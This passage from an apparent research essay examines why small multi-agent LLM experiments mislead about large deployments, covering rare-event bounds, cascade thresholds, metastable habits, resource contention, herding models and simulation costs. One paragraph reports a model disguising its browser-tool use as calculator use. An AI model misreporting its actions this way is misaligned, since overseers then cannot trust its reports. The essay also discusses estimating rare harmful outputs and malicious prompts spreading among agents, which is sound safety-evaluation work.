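Mixing models doesn't reduce shared error that comes from the agents' surroundings. Ross and colleagues put LLM traders in a simulated market and showed them all commentary claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were LLMs, prices strayed five to seven times as far from the true value as they did with traders who bought and sold at random. Each market used a single model, but the commentary misled all three models tested, so a mixture of them would probably have failed too. With neutral commentary, all three kept prices closer to the true value than the random traders did, so agents that act alike can improve a market when their information is sound.

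Variety among the other agents also doesn't remove the error of a hub they all rely on. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes 21 investment agents, warns that errors from one shared model could turn their apparent variety into "a single hidden bet". It recommends using several models and adding conventional optimisation programs. These programs don't have a language model's misconceptions, but they will make the same mistake as the agents if both use the same false prices.

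## Rare events, cascades and the length of a run

A larger population makes more decisions, and this alone can produce behaviour that never appeared in a test. Premise 5 is that the experiment included enough decisions, and ran long enough, to show the behaviour that matters.

Suppose an agent does something harmful once in a million decisions. If 50 agents make 100 decisions each, the experiment has a 0.5% chance of containing even one such event. A million agents that make 100 decisions each will produce about 100 events. The rate per decision is the same in both cases, and the agents need not interact.

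### What a clean test allows

If the harmful event has probability p in each decision, the chance of no events in n independent decisions is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a researcher who sees no events in n decisions can be 95% confident that the rate is at most 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends the rule to surgeons, who might otherwise take a series of operations without complications as proof of safety.

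After 5,000 clean decisions the bound is 3/5,000, or 0.06%. At that rate, the million agents would produce 60,000 harmful events in their 100 million decisions. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million clean decisions, 600 times as many as in the experiment.

The figure of 60,000 is an upper limit, not a forecast. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using such a bound as a cautious estimate in later calculations may backfire. They prefer to combine the test results with other knowledge about the rate. When the test contains no events, the estimate depends heavily on the starting assumption. Assuming beforehand that every rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely gives about 20,000 expected events at deployment, while another common "neutral" assumption gives 10,000.

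The rule also requires independent trials. For an event that involves the whole group, such as a market crash, each run is a single trial however many decisions it contains. Twenty runs without a crash are compatible with a crash in 14% of runs.

### Forecasting failures that the test did not contain

A test can give more information if it records how close each prompt came to causing a failure. The Anthropic-led study *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) measured the probability that each test prompt would produce a given harmful output. It then used extreme-value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, to forecast the highest such probability in a much larger set of prompts.

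Suppose the riskiest 1% of prompts have at least a 10^−6 chance of producing the output, and the riskiest 0.1% at least a 10^−4 chance. The exponent shrinks in size from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. The method assumes that it shrinks by the same factor with every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The riskiest prompt in 10,000 would then have a chance of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%. In practice, Jones and colleagues fitted a straight line to the ten highest test scores, on a scale where this pattern is linear.

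They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for sets of up to 90,000. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time, and 86% when they used 900 prompts to forecast for 90,000. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some misses were much larger. Forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

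Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment prompts come from the same distribution, and that nobody adapts their prompts to the model. They extrapolated by at most a factor of 1,000. Going from 5,000 decisions to 100 million is a factor of 20,000, so a company with only the small experiment would have to extrapolate well beyond the range they checked.

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, showed that even within that range the forecast can be far too low if deployment contains a rare kind of prompt that the test set lacks. For example, a test of a million prompts will probably miss a kind that occurs once in a hundred million, but ten billion prompts will include about a hundred. On real user prompts marked as toxic, the forecast was too low for all eleven models they tested. They propose fine-tuning a model so that its worst failures follow the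 line more closely. This greatly reduced the forecast error in their main experiments, but they trained only models of up to 8 billion parameters.

Another approach is to make the rare event common and then correct for the change. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) altered a model's internal activations to make harmful answers more likely. They weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. The average weight across all samples, with harmless answers counted as zero, estimates the original rate. With this method, 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They also showed that testing one answer per prompt can greatly understate the risk. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely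 next word, but 74% of them at least once in 10,000 random samples.

Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, instead estimate the probability of a rare event in stages. For example, they find the most extreme tenth of responses, search near the prompts that produced them, take the most extreme tenth of the new responses, and multiply the probabilities. The method doesn't need access to a model's internals, but the prompts come from an artificial distribution, so the result doesn't estimate how often the behaviour would occur in use.

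Prompts from real use avoid that difficulty. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes a method that replays past conversations using a new model and counts its undesired responses. The typical forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, but the method cannot measure behaviours rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. Behaviour at that rate would still occur 500 times in 100 million decisions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues report one much larger error in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They forecast that GPT-5.4 would disguise its use of a browser tool as use of a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 turns, but the actual figure was 35.2. They attribute most of the error to differences between the simulated and real tools.

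### Cascades that run out of agents

All these methods examine one model's responses, so they leave out failures that spread between agents. Let α be the average number of other agents to which an affected agent passes an error. The first agent affects α others on average, those affect α² more, and so on. If α is below 1, the average total is

1 + α + α² + … = 1/(1 − α),

which is 10 agents at α = 0.9 and 100 at α = 0.99. If α is above 1, the sum has no limit, although many cascades still die out early.

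This model is a branching process, and it assumes that there are always fresh agents to affect. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012), in *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, worked out a version for infections. An infected individual recovers before infecting anyone with probability 1/(1 + α). Otherwise it infects a second individual, and the outbreak ends only if both lines of infection die out. The probability q that the outbreak dies out therefore satisfies

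q = 1/(1 + α) + [α/(1 + α)]q².

The solutions are 1 and 1/α, and the smaller one applies. At α = 1.1, 91% of outbreaks die out by themselves. At exactly α = 1 they all do, but about one in 18 reaches 100 individuals first, and one in 1,800 reaches a million.

A finite group cuts off these largest cascades. In an earlier paper, *Size of Outbreaks Near the Epidemic Threshold*, Ben-Naim and Krapivsky estimate where. Once n of N individuals have caught the infection, fewer remain to catch it, which lowers α from 1 to about 1 − n/N. The average outbreak at that lower value is N/n. If outbreaks larger than n never happen, the average at α = 1 is about √n. Setting the two equal gives

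n = N^(2/3).

The largest cascades thus involve roughly 14 agents in a group of 50 and 10,000 in a group of a million. Simulations with up to a billion individuals agree closely with this law. The power depends on what stops the cascade. If individuals can be reinfected, the largest outbreaks grow in proportion to N. Kojima, Hosoda and colleagues found another kind of cut-off in a model where high activity suppresses itself (*Finite-size scaling and cutoff functions of critical avalanches under cubic saturation*, 2026).

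The cut-off also makes it hard to tell whether α is above or below 1. Values of α within about N^(−1/3) of 1 give similar results, a range of 0.99 to 1.01 for a million agents but roughly 0.7 to 1.3 for 50. The middle column below follows from the infection model's rules.

| α | Chance that a cascade reaches at least 9 of 50 agents | Largest cascades among a million agents |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 13% | practically never above 3,000 |
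| 1 | 17% | about 10,000 |
| 1.1 | 21% | about 176,000, in 1 of every 11 cascades |

A researcher would need about 200 cascades at each setting to distinguish 13% from 21%. With 20 cascades, an error that stays contained at any scale would look the same as one that could reach a sixth of the deployed population.

Experiments with LLM agents have been smaller than this. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (Niu, Shu and Zhao, 2026) describes tests in which a false claim started with one of six Grok 4.3 agents. A third of the agents that received the claim directly from the first agent adopted it, so the first agent convinced an average of 0.67 others when it had two contacts, 1.33 with four and 1.67 with five. A branching process would die out with two contacts and could grow without limit with four or five. But in the tasks that Niu and colleagues ran to the end,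 only a third of the other agents adopted the claim with either four or five contacts. With five contacts, the first message had already reached every other agent. In their simulations with 32 agents, the chance of an outbreak rose smoothly from 4.6% to 19.6% as the calculated equivalent of α rose from 0.64 to 1.20.

Some cascades are far enough from the threshold that this does not matter. Eziz (2026) found in *Fast Response or Silence* that posts in Moltbook's first week drew an average of 5.57 direct replies, but each of those replies drew only 0.153 further replies on average. A group of 50 would be enough to show that such chains die out quickly, but not to show the rare posts that, as De Marzo and colleagues found, attract extensive discussion. The platform's ranking of posts may also have kept the chains short, and replying is different from adopting an error, so α could be much higher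 for other behaviour.

### States that outlast the experiment

Suppose agents can pick up a habit, drop it and pick it up again. Each agent keeps the habit for an hour on average and, while few others have it, passes it on to α = 1.5 agents in that time. The mean-field equation predicts that the share of agents with the habit will settle at a third and stay there forever. In a finite population, chance eventually leads to a moment when no agent has the habit, and nobody is left to pass it on. A state that looks settled but eventually ends this way is called metastable. *Fluctuation effects in metapopulation models* (2010) points out that this happens in every finite population in such a model.

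*Extinction of metastable stochastic populations* (2009) gives the ingredients for calculating the average lifetime, which grows roughly as

e^(N(ln α + 1/α − 1)).

| Agents | Average life of the habit at α = 1.5 |
|---|---|
| 50 | about 4 days |
| 100 | about 12 weeks |
| 200 | more than 200 years |
| 1,000 | about 10^27 years |

A researcher who watched 50 agents for a month would almost certainly see the habit disappear and might call it a fad. The same habit would be effectively permanent among a thousand agents. A small experiment can therefore overstate how much a large population will change, as with the majority reversals in the mean-field section.

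A short run can cause the opposite mistake. If the researcher watches 100 agents for eight days, the habit will survive about nine times in ten and look permanent, but the same 100 agents deployed for two years would almost certainly lose it. Eight days is long enough to reach the metastable state, which takes about 2 ln N hours starting from a single agent, or 28 hours for a million agents, but too short to show that state ending. Large groups can also look undecided just because they are slow to agree, as in Tanaka's naming game.

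The rule of three also works for waiting times if a switch is equally likely at any moment. If twenty 100-hour runs pass without a switch, the researcher can be 95% confident that the average wait is at least a third of the 2,000 hours observed, or about 670 hours. Extending this to other group sizes requires knowing how the wait depends on N. Below the threshold, α = 1, an infection's average lifetime levels off as the population grows, according to *Extinction and quasi-stationarity for discrete-time, endemic SIS and SIR models* (2020). Near the threshold, *Infection Spreading and Stochastic Extinction* (2026) found that the average lifetime on a grid grows only as a power of the grid's width. Measuring lifetimes at three or four group sizes could show which case applies, even if none of the groups is large.

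### Measles in villages and cities

The statistician Maurice Bartlett studied the same problem in the 1950s using measles records. In small towns the disease repeatedly died out and returned only when someone brought it back, while in large cities it never disappeared. He called the population size separating these two outcomes the critical community size. The usual figure is roughly 250,000 people, though *Urban Scaling of Health Outcomes* gives Bartlett's threshold as 300,000 to 400,000. The boundary is gradual and depends partly on definitions. Bartlett counted a disease as having faded out after three weeks without a new reported case, according to *Seasonality and the persistence and invasion of measles*. *Determination of critical community size from an HIV/AIDS model* describes his threshold as the size at which the infection has a 50% chance of disappearing within the average fade-out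 time.

Measles leaves survivors immune for life, so in a closed community only children born since the last epidemic can catch it. Each case takes about two weeks to cause the next, so an unbroken chain needs at least 26 cases a year. A village of 500 people with an annual birth rate of 20 per thousand has only 10 births a year. Measles cannot persist there, however long or carefully anyone observes the village.

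With the same birth rate, a town of 1,300 people would have 26 births a year, just enough to sustain measles if every case caused exactly one other. But measles spreads so fast that it infects most of the susceptible children within months. Very few cases then remain until enough children have been born for another epidemic, and in a small town the disease can easily die out by chance during that time. This is why the critical size is about 200 times that minimum.

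A village study would still have shown that measles spreads easily. *The effect of seasonal birth pulses on pathogen persistence* distinguishes a pathogen's ability to invade a population from its ability to persist there. By a standard approximation, one case starts an epidemic with probability 1 − 1/R₀, where R₀ is the number of people one case infects when nobody is immune. For measles, R₀ is around 15, so the probability is about 93%. An observer in the village would see measles cause an explosive outbreak and then disappear. Repeating the study in a thousand isolated villages would only make it look more certain that measles dies out.

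The same problem affects research on animal diseases. *Modelling transmission of Middle East respiratory syndrome coronavirus in camel populations* estimates that the virus needs 10,000 to 70,000 camels to persist, well above reported herd sizes. This critical size is larger when the animals live in weakly connected groups. National data, by contrast, can hide local disappearances, because a disease may be absent from one town while it spreads in another. *Think globally, act locally* found that only 11 of 144 countries had reported any month without measles.

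A malicious prompt that fools each AI agent only once might behave like measles. It would spread quickly through a small test group and die out, but it could persist in a large population that new agents keep joining. The rate at which agents join would then matter as much as the size of the population. De Marzo and colleagues found that the rate at which new agents joined Moltbook fell by a factor of more than 100 after the first few weeks, which would make it much harder for such a prompt to persist there.

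## What else changes when the population grows

Premise 6 of the opening argument is that the surroundings grow in step with the population. To test it, a researcher must first decide what stays fixed as N grows. Suppose the 50 purchasing agents from the first section each deal with five others and compete for 40 units of stock. At least three different markets of a million agents could count as larger versions of this market.

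| What stays fixed | 50 agents | 1,000,000 agents |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts per agent | 5 | 5 |
| Density, the share of the population that each agent deals with | 10%, or 5 agents | 10%, or 100,000 agents |
| Total resource | 40 units, or 0.8 per agent | 40 units, or 0.00004 per agent |

At N = 50 these are all the same market, so an experiment of that size cannot distinguish between them, and the choice has to be based on knowledge of the deployment.

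A larger population may also have more options to choose from. In their study of tipping, Flint and colleagues found that a committed minority too small to replace a convention directly can sometimes do it in two stages, by first moving the population to a third convention. Fewer than 10% of the two-stage routes needed less total commitment than the direct route, but a test with only two options would miss them.

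### More agents on the same servers

In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) gave 16 agents one job each and a choice of two servers. Server A could process six jobs per round and server B two. In one test, agents running OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna could see how many requests each server had received and rejected in the previous round. In all 12 groups, all 16 agents chose A, the ten that A rejected moved to B, and the eight still waiting went back to A. When the researchers hid the counts, rejected agents mostly tried A again, and the group finished sooner.

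In another test, server A recovered from a failure while the status report still listed it as unavailable. The researchers told the nine remaining agents that a request to A had just succeeded. If m agents choose A and b choose B, the number of jobs completed is

min(m, 6) + min(b, 2),

which can reach eight. Agents running Claude Haiku 5.5 that knew A could recover all chose A in each of 24 runs, so they completed six jobs and left B idle. An agent that expected the other eight to choose A would have been certain of a place at B, compared with a 6 in 9 chance at A. All five models in the study left some capacity unused.

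Ezaki and colleagues tested only one population size, but the formula also predicts the results of the same choices at other sizes. If the number of agents grows a hundredfold, from nine to 900, and both capacities grow with it, agents that all choose A still use 75% of the capacity. Agents that each independently choose A three times in four would go from using 92% of it to nearly all of it. If the capacities instead stay at six and two, 900 independent agents will almost always fill both servers, but 892 of them will fail to complete their jobs.

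Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, directly varied the ratio of capacity (C) to population (N). Seven small language models, each with 124 to 410 million parameters, repeatedly chose whether to use a resource that had room for C of them. If more than C tried, the system overloaded and those that had held back won the round. Groups of different models that learned from their results almost never overloaded the resource when C was above about 60% of N. When C was below about half of N, they did worse than agents that each decided by coin toss. The crossover stayed near C/N = 0.5 in groups of 7, 11 and 15.

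By this rule, a mixed group of learning agents would suit five charging points shared by seven cars (a ratio of 0.71) but not by 15 cars (0.33). The comparison favours the coin-tossers, though, because each tries with probability C/N, which makes average demand equal to capacity. Group size also matters when the ratio is fixed. At C/N = 2/7, coin-tossers overload the resource in 32% of rounds with seven agents and in almost half of rounds with 7,000, although the excess in the larger group is typically only 1% or 2% of capacity. Johnson notes that extremely large populations remain untested.

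### The minority game

The minority game is a well-studied model of agents that gain by being on the less crowded side. Damien Challet and Yi-Cheng Zhang introduced it in 1997, adapting a problem about when to visit a popular bar. In each round, an odd number of agents, N, choose between two sides, and the smaller side wins (Yeung and Zhang, 2008, *Minority Games*). All agents see which side won each of the last M rounds. Each round has two possible winners, so there are 2^M possible histories.

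A strategy is a table that assigns a side to every history. Each agent receives two strategies at random and keeps them for the whole game. After every round, each strategy gains a point if it would have picked the winning side and loses one otherwise. The agent always uses its higher-scoring strategy.

The smaller the variance in the size of each side, the more agents win. Divided by N, this variance depends on N and M almost entirely through the ratio

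2^M/N.

The transition is at a ratio of about 0.34, where the variance is well below what coin tossing would give. Savit, Manuca and Riolo discovered this scaling, and in their simulations with 11 to 1,001 agents, reported in *Adaptive Competition, Market Efficiency, Phase Transitions and Spin-Glasses*, the variance was lowest at a ratio nearer 0.5. The variance grows in proportion to N above the transition, as it does for independent agents, and as N² below it.

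| Agents | Memory, M | 2^M/N | Compared with coin tossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 6 | 0.63 | Better |
| 10,001 | 6 | 0.006 | Much worse |
| 10,001 | 12 | 0.41 | Better |
| 1,000,001 | 19 | 0.52 | Better |

With M = 6, the transition occurs at about 190 agents. A researcher who tested 101 agents would see them divide well between the two sides, with no sign of the crowding that appears at 10,001.

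Savit and colleagues explain the crowding by tracking what happens each time the same history occurs. Suppose side 1 wins the first time. Every strategy that gives side 1 for that history then gains a point. If each agent's two strategies are otherwise level, an agent will choose side 0 the second time only if both of its strategies give side 0. That is true of about a quarter of the agents, so three quarters crowd onto side 1 and lose. Their loss brings the scores level again, and the agents split almost evenly the third time.

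The crowds are smaller with M = 6 because results after the other 63 histories usually push an agent's two scores too far apart for one round to reverse their order. The gap between the scores is of order √(2^M), so roughly N/√(2^M) agents switch together. Squaring that number and dividing by N gives a variance per agent of order N/2^M, which depends only on the ratio of N to 2^M. With numerical factors included, this argument puts the variance among 10,001 agents at roughly 50 times the coin-tossing value. The typical departure from an even split is then about 3.5 percentage points instead of 0.5, and adding more agents does not reduce it.

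Lengthening the agents' memory reverses the crowding. With a memory of M rounds, only about 2^(M+1) strategies differ substantially from one another. Each extra round doubles the number of histories and of these strategies, so it offsets a doubling of the population. When M = 6, there are about 128 such strategies, but 10,001 agents hold 20,002 strategies between them, so many agents must react alike. When M = 12, there are about 8,192, and far fewer agents move together. If the memory is much longer than this, the agents can no longer exploit the history and do about as well as if they tossed coins.

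Yeung and Zhang report Andrea Cavagna's finding that replacing the real history with a random string hardly changes the variance, provided every agent sees the same string. A longer string helps because it gives the randomly drawn strategies more chances to differ.

Copies of one language model with the same prompt have no such random differences, so a longer history would not necessarily spread them out, but different inputs might. Ezaki and colleagues gave each agent a number without saying what the number was for. With GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, groups in which every agent had a different number spread their requests across the servers better and completed more jobs than groups in which all agents had the same number.

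### Herding models that become too calm

In models of financial herding, enlarging the population can remove the behaviour the model was built to explain. Kirman (1993), in *Ants, Rationality, and Recruitment*, began with ants that, given two identical food sources, mostly gathered at one and later switched to the other. He explained this pattern by proposing that ants recruit one another at random, and economists later applied the same model to traders who switch between optimism and pessimism.

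Suppose each trader has D contacts on average and changes its view at the rate

a + λ × (number of contacts with the opposite view).

Here a is the rate at which traders change their minds independently, and λ is the influence of each contact. Alfarano and Milaković (2007), in *Should Network Structure Matter in Agent-Based Finance?*, used a mean-field approximation to derive the variance of the share of optimists:

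variance = 1/[4(2ε + 1)], where ε = aN/(λD).

If D stays fixed, ε grows with N and the variance eventually falls as 1/N, but the variance stays the same if D grows in proportion to N. The table uses a = 0.5 and λ = 1.

| Traders | Contacts per trader | ε | Standard deviation of the share of optimists |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 500 | 0.5 | 0.35 |
| 10,000 | 500 | 10 | 0.11 |
| 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
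| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 0.5 | 0.35 |

When ε is below 1, the market spends most of its time near one extreme or the other. *A Note on Institutional Hierarchy and Volatility in Financial Markets* (Alfarano, Milaković and Raddant, 2011) simulated the cases in the first two rows. With 500 traders, opinion swung abruptly, and large price changes came in clusters, as they do in real markets. With 10,000 traders, opinion moved smoothly and price changes followed a bell curve. Economists call this effect of population size N-dependence. Real markets have far more than 500 traders and still show the clusters, so the small model's realistic result is weak evidence that this kind of herding causes them.

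*Network structure and N-dependence in agent-based herding models* (2009), the published version of Alfarano and Milaković's paper, concludes that the network of contacts has a crucial effect on the market as a whole, and that differences in traders' behaviour matter much less. Of the common types of network it examines, only a random graph with a constant chance of a link between any two traders preserves the fluctuations as N grows. But keeping that chance constant makes the model less realistic. Going from 500 traders to a million multiplies each trader's contacts by 2,000, and the influence of other people's opinions, relative to the trader's own reconsideration, grows by the same factor.

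Alfarano and colleagues propose a more plausible structure, in which a core of fund managers influence one another and each manager has their own followers, who copy them. If 500 managers have 2,000 followers each, the million followers swing exactly as much as the 500 managers. The swings are larger if some managers have more followers than others. A million AI agents that take their views from 500 others could be as volatile as those 500, even if each of the million has only one contact.

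### Displacement and staged rollouts

Economists face the problem of a fixed resource when they test policies on a few people. Suppose 100 people compete for 20 jobs, and a coached person is twice as likely to get one as an uncoached person.

| Share coached | Chance of a job with coaching | Chance without coaching |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 20% |
| 10% | 36% | 18% |
| 50% | 27% | 13% |
| 100% | 20% | – |

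A pilot that coaches 10% would find an advantage of 18 percentage points, although coaching everyone would create no jobs. The harm to the uncoached is hard to notice in the pilot because it is spread over 90 people, who each lose about two points.

*Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in France designed to detect this effect. The experiment offered intensive job counselling to educated young people who had been out of work for months. The researchers sorted 235 local labour markets into groups of five similar ones. Within each group, they randomly assigned the markets to offer counselling to 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of eligible job seekers, then randomly selected who would receive the offer.

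Nobody in the 0% markets is offered the programme, so comparing job seekers there with those who miss out in the other markets shows how people are affected when their competitors get help. In early results that Crépon and colleagues presented in 2012, unemployed men who were offered counselling were 5.1 percentage points more likely to find a lasting fixed-term job than men in the same market who were not. But compared with men in the 0% markets, those without an offer in the programme markets were 3.9 points less likely to find such a job, and those with an offer were only 1.2 points more likely. An ordinary pilot would have put the gain at 5.1 points, because its comparison group would have come from the same market.

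The results for women showed no displacement. *Job Placement and Displacement* (2013), a briefing by J-PAL, the research network that publicised the study, reports that displacement was strongest where eligible job seekers competed for a limited number of jobs. The gains had disappeared after twelve months, according to a separate J-PAL summary.

A company that wants to release purchasing agents could borrow this design. It would choose many markets that trade little with one another, such as separate cities, and randomly set the share of buyers in each who receive an agent. If buyers without agents pay more where agents are common, the savings of buyers with agents come partly at the expense of those without. If those savings shrink as the share rises, the advantage of having an agent will be smaller after a full release. The company should also leave some markets without agents for long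 enough to see whether the gains last.

Such a rollout can detect only effects that stay within a market. If buyers in every city share a national supplier, the agents also raise prices in cities without agents, and the comparison understates the harm. The company has also tested N only up to the size of its largest market. If every buyer in 50 towns of 10,000 people has an agent, there are half a million agents in total, but at most 10,000 compete in any one town. Estimates can also be imprecise. Even with 235 markets, the early estimate for men was compatible with a loss of 1.3 points or a gain of 3.7, and with anything in between.

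### Simulated groups of different sizes

*OASIS* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared groups of 196, 10,196 and 100,196 agents running Llama 3 8B in a social-media simulator. The agents discussed whether a writer should risk attempting a great novel or keep producing ordinary ones. After 30 time steps, the researchers asked the same 196 agents in each group for advice. These agents' answers were more varied in the larger groups, and GPT-4o-mini judged them more helpful.

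Questioning the same 196 agents was a good choice, because the new members' answers could otherwise have changed the result. But adding agents changed more than N. The 196 had profiles based on real users, while a language model invented the profiles of the added agents. More agents also wrote more posts, which gave the recommender more to choose from. Either of these differences, or N itself, could explain the improvement. Adding silent readers while holding the number and variety of posts constant would help to separate these causes.

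In a second comparison, Yang and colleagues showed agents false statements that started with one like, one dislike or neither. With 100 agents, the starting vote made no visible difference. With 10,000, agents disagreed significantly more in their comments on statements that started with a dislike. The larger group may have caused this difference, since later agents in it can respond to many more votes and comments. The effect may also have existed at both sizes but been too small to detect with 100 agents.

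### Moltbook

Moltbook offers evidence from a large population that no researcher designed, but its size is uncertain. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* reports over two million registered agents, while *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) recorded a homepage count of more than 2.8 million. Only 184,909 agents had posted or commented by October. About 17,000 people operated the first 1.5 million accounts, an average of 88 each. If operators give all their agents similar instructions, the effective number of agents may be closer to the number of operators.

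*MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) followed 148,000 agents during the first month. Agents responded strongly to social rewards, adopted the norms of particular communities and enforced them on others. De Marzo and colleagues studied 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from a period of more than eight months, and compared the results with earlier findings on human users of Reddit and Twitter.

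Attention to a post faded much as it does among people, with the rate of new comments falling roughly in inverse proportion to the post's age. On Reddit, upvotes grow in proportion to the number of comments, but on Moltbook they grew as the number of comments to the power 0.79, so a discussion ten times as long had only about six times as many upvotes. De Marzo and colleagues checked whether downvotes, the author's standing or the age of the post could explain this, and none did. Longer discussions were wider but no deeper, with a median depth of three replies at any length.

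The number of agents active in a week fell by more than a factor of ten after the launch, which allows a rough test of the effect of population size within one platform. Attention faded in the same way in seven monthly samples from February to August, so this pattern does not seem to depend much on the number of active agents. However, the cutoff in the distribution of comments per post, mentioned earlier, was absent at launch and appeared later. The smaller population could have caused this change, but so could the departure of agents that people had set up only to try the site.

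De Marzo and colleagues also argue that, because of Moltbook's most connected agents, there is no threshold below which misinformation dies out. But this result from network theory holds only for an infinite population, where there is no upper limit on how many contacts an agent can have. Every finite network has such a limit, so its threshold is above zero.

Several features of Moltbook make it hard to compare with a laboratory group. People write the agents' instructions and can intervene directly, and nobody can verify how often they do. Many of the agents are also used as personal assistants or coding tools, and may bring memories and instructions from that work. Spam bots flooded 0.8% of posts with about 10 million comments, about half of all those collected, and De Marzo and colleagues had to remove them before their analysis. Their data covered nearly all new posts at launch, but about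 85% from June.

The platform's rules may have changed too. *Form Without Function* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Meta bought the platform in March 2026, which was about six weeks into the period that De Marzo and colleagues studied. An owner can change how the site ranks posts or admits agents, and either change could alter collective behaviour even if N stayed constant. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites a finding that 10% of posts received 96.64% of all upvotes. A laboratory group of 24 agents without a ranked feed might share its attention far more evenly, but that difference would not isolate the effect of growing from 24 agents to 184,909. A fairer comparison would give small groups of the same agents the same instructions and kind of feed.

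## The cost of large experiments and the cheap models that replace agents

To find out how behaviour changes with N, a researcher has to run large groups as well as small ones, and large groups are expensive. If a language model makes every decision, a study costs

agents × steps × tokens per decision × price per token × runs × conditions.

Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes and generates, each about three quarters of an English word on average. Conditions are the settings the study compares. Because the factors multiply, researchers with a fixed budget must choose between more agents and more runs.

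### What a million agents would cost

Yang and colleagues publish a measured figure for OASIS, their social-media simulator. If 100 agents all act, one step takes 335,600 input tokens and 16,750 output tokens, which is 3,356 and about 168 per agent. A million agents over 100 steps would therefore need

1,000,000 × 100 × 3,356 ≈ 3.4 × 10^11

input tokens in a single run. At GPT-4o's list prices of $2.50 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, that run would cost about $1 million. Ten conditions with 20 runs each would cost $200 million.

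Simulators reduce this cost by letting only some agents act in each step. In a test with a million agents, Yang and colleagues gave ordinary users a 1% chance of acting in each step. The same setting would cut the cost of the example to about $10,000. But the average agent would then make only one decision in 100 steps, so the run would in effect be much shorter.

Researchers sometimes publish the cost of small studies. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a community of GPT-4o agents that work in factories, send messages, and can help or attack one another. They changed the values that the prompts assigned to the agents. The 312 runs averaged 46 steps, with about 16 agents alive at a time, and used 1.32 billion tokens in total. The paper gives the total cost as "$37,37", but the token counts come to $3,737 at the prices above.

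Each agent made about five calls per step, to assess its situation, send and answer messages, choose its actions and summarise the day. With a million agents alive at a time, the same study would cost about $235 million, even if prompts got no longer. Cost also limits other parts of a study. Zhang and colleagues ran most value settings only three times, and they limited the agents' memory to three days partly to save money.

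Prompts do become longer if each agent reads about all the others, as in the experiment by De Marzo and colleagues. Suppose the fixed part of such a prompt takes 500 tokens and each listed agent takes five. One round, in which each of N agents decides once, then takes

N × [500 + 5(N − 1)]

tokens. That is 5.5 million tokens for 1,000 agents and 5 × 10^12 for a million, so multiplying N by a thousand multiplies the cost by about 900,000. In groups well below 100, the fixed part dominates and the cost looks almost proportional to N, so a pilot with 10 and 20 agents would give little warning of the N² growth.

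The number of rounds may also rise. In Tanaka's naming game, the time to consensus is proportional to N, so the total cost grows as N² even with short prompts.

### Waiting and memory

Buying more hardware doesn't help when agents have to wait for one another. If agents update strictly one at a time and each call takes a second, one round of a million agents takes 11.6 days no matter how many GPUs are used.

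Simulated towns usually let agents act in parallel, but every agent must wait for the slowest one before the next step begins. *AI Metropolis* (Xie, Kang and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect in a town of 25 agents. A simulated day took about 57,000 language model calls, but on average fewer than two were in progress at once. Most of the waiting was unnecessary, because an agent's next step depended on fewer than one other agent on average.

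Their scheduler lets an agent run ahead of the others as long as none of them could have come within its sight. Agents in this town see four squares in each direction and move at most one square per step. If the nearest agent that has fallen behind is 20 squares away, the leading agent can get 15 steps ahead before it has to wait. Simulations ran 1.3 to 4.15 times as fast as when all agents waited for each other after every step. This works only if information travels slowly. When every agent reads the same list or feed, each depends on all the others and none can run ahead. The tests with up to 1,000 agents joined copies of the small town and replayed recorded answers, so they measured speed and not how 1,000 agents would behave.

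GPU memory also limits the number of agents, because each may need its own small add-on to the model and a stored version of the start of its prompt. In tests reported in *ScaleSim* (Pan, Shen and colleagues, 2026), one H100 GPU held about 125 such agents, so keeping a million loaded would take about 8,000 GPUs. Only about a fifth of the agents needed the model at any moment. Its system estimates which agents will need the model next and loads their data in advance, which made runs up to 1.74 times as fast. The time per step still rose roughly in proportion to the number of agents.

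Yang and colleagues' measurements of OASIS show that GPU time can grow faster than the population. With 10,000 agents, a step took 0.2 hours on two A100 GPUs. With a million agents, it took 18 hours on 27 of them, so 100 steps would take 75 days. The larger simulation had 100 times as many agents, and they wrote about 100 times as many posts and comments, but it used about 1,200 times as much GPU time. A single GPU handled the recommendations at every size, which may have slowed the rest of the simulation.

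### How far falling prices help

Language models of a given ability tend to become cheaper over time. If the price fell tenfold every year, the $1 million run would cost $10,000 after two years.

For a fixed budget, each tenfold fall in price allows ten times as many agents if prompts stay the same length, but only about three times as many if every agent reads about all the others. If prices fell tenfold each year, going from 1,000 agents to a million would take three years in the first case and about six in the second.

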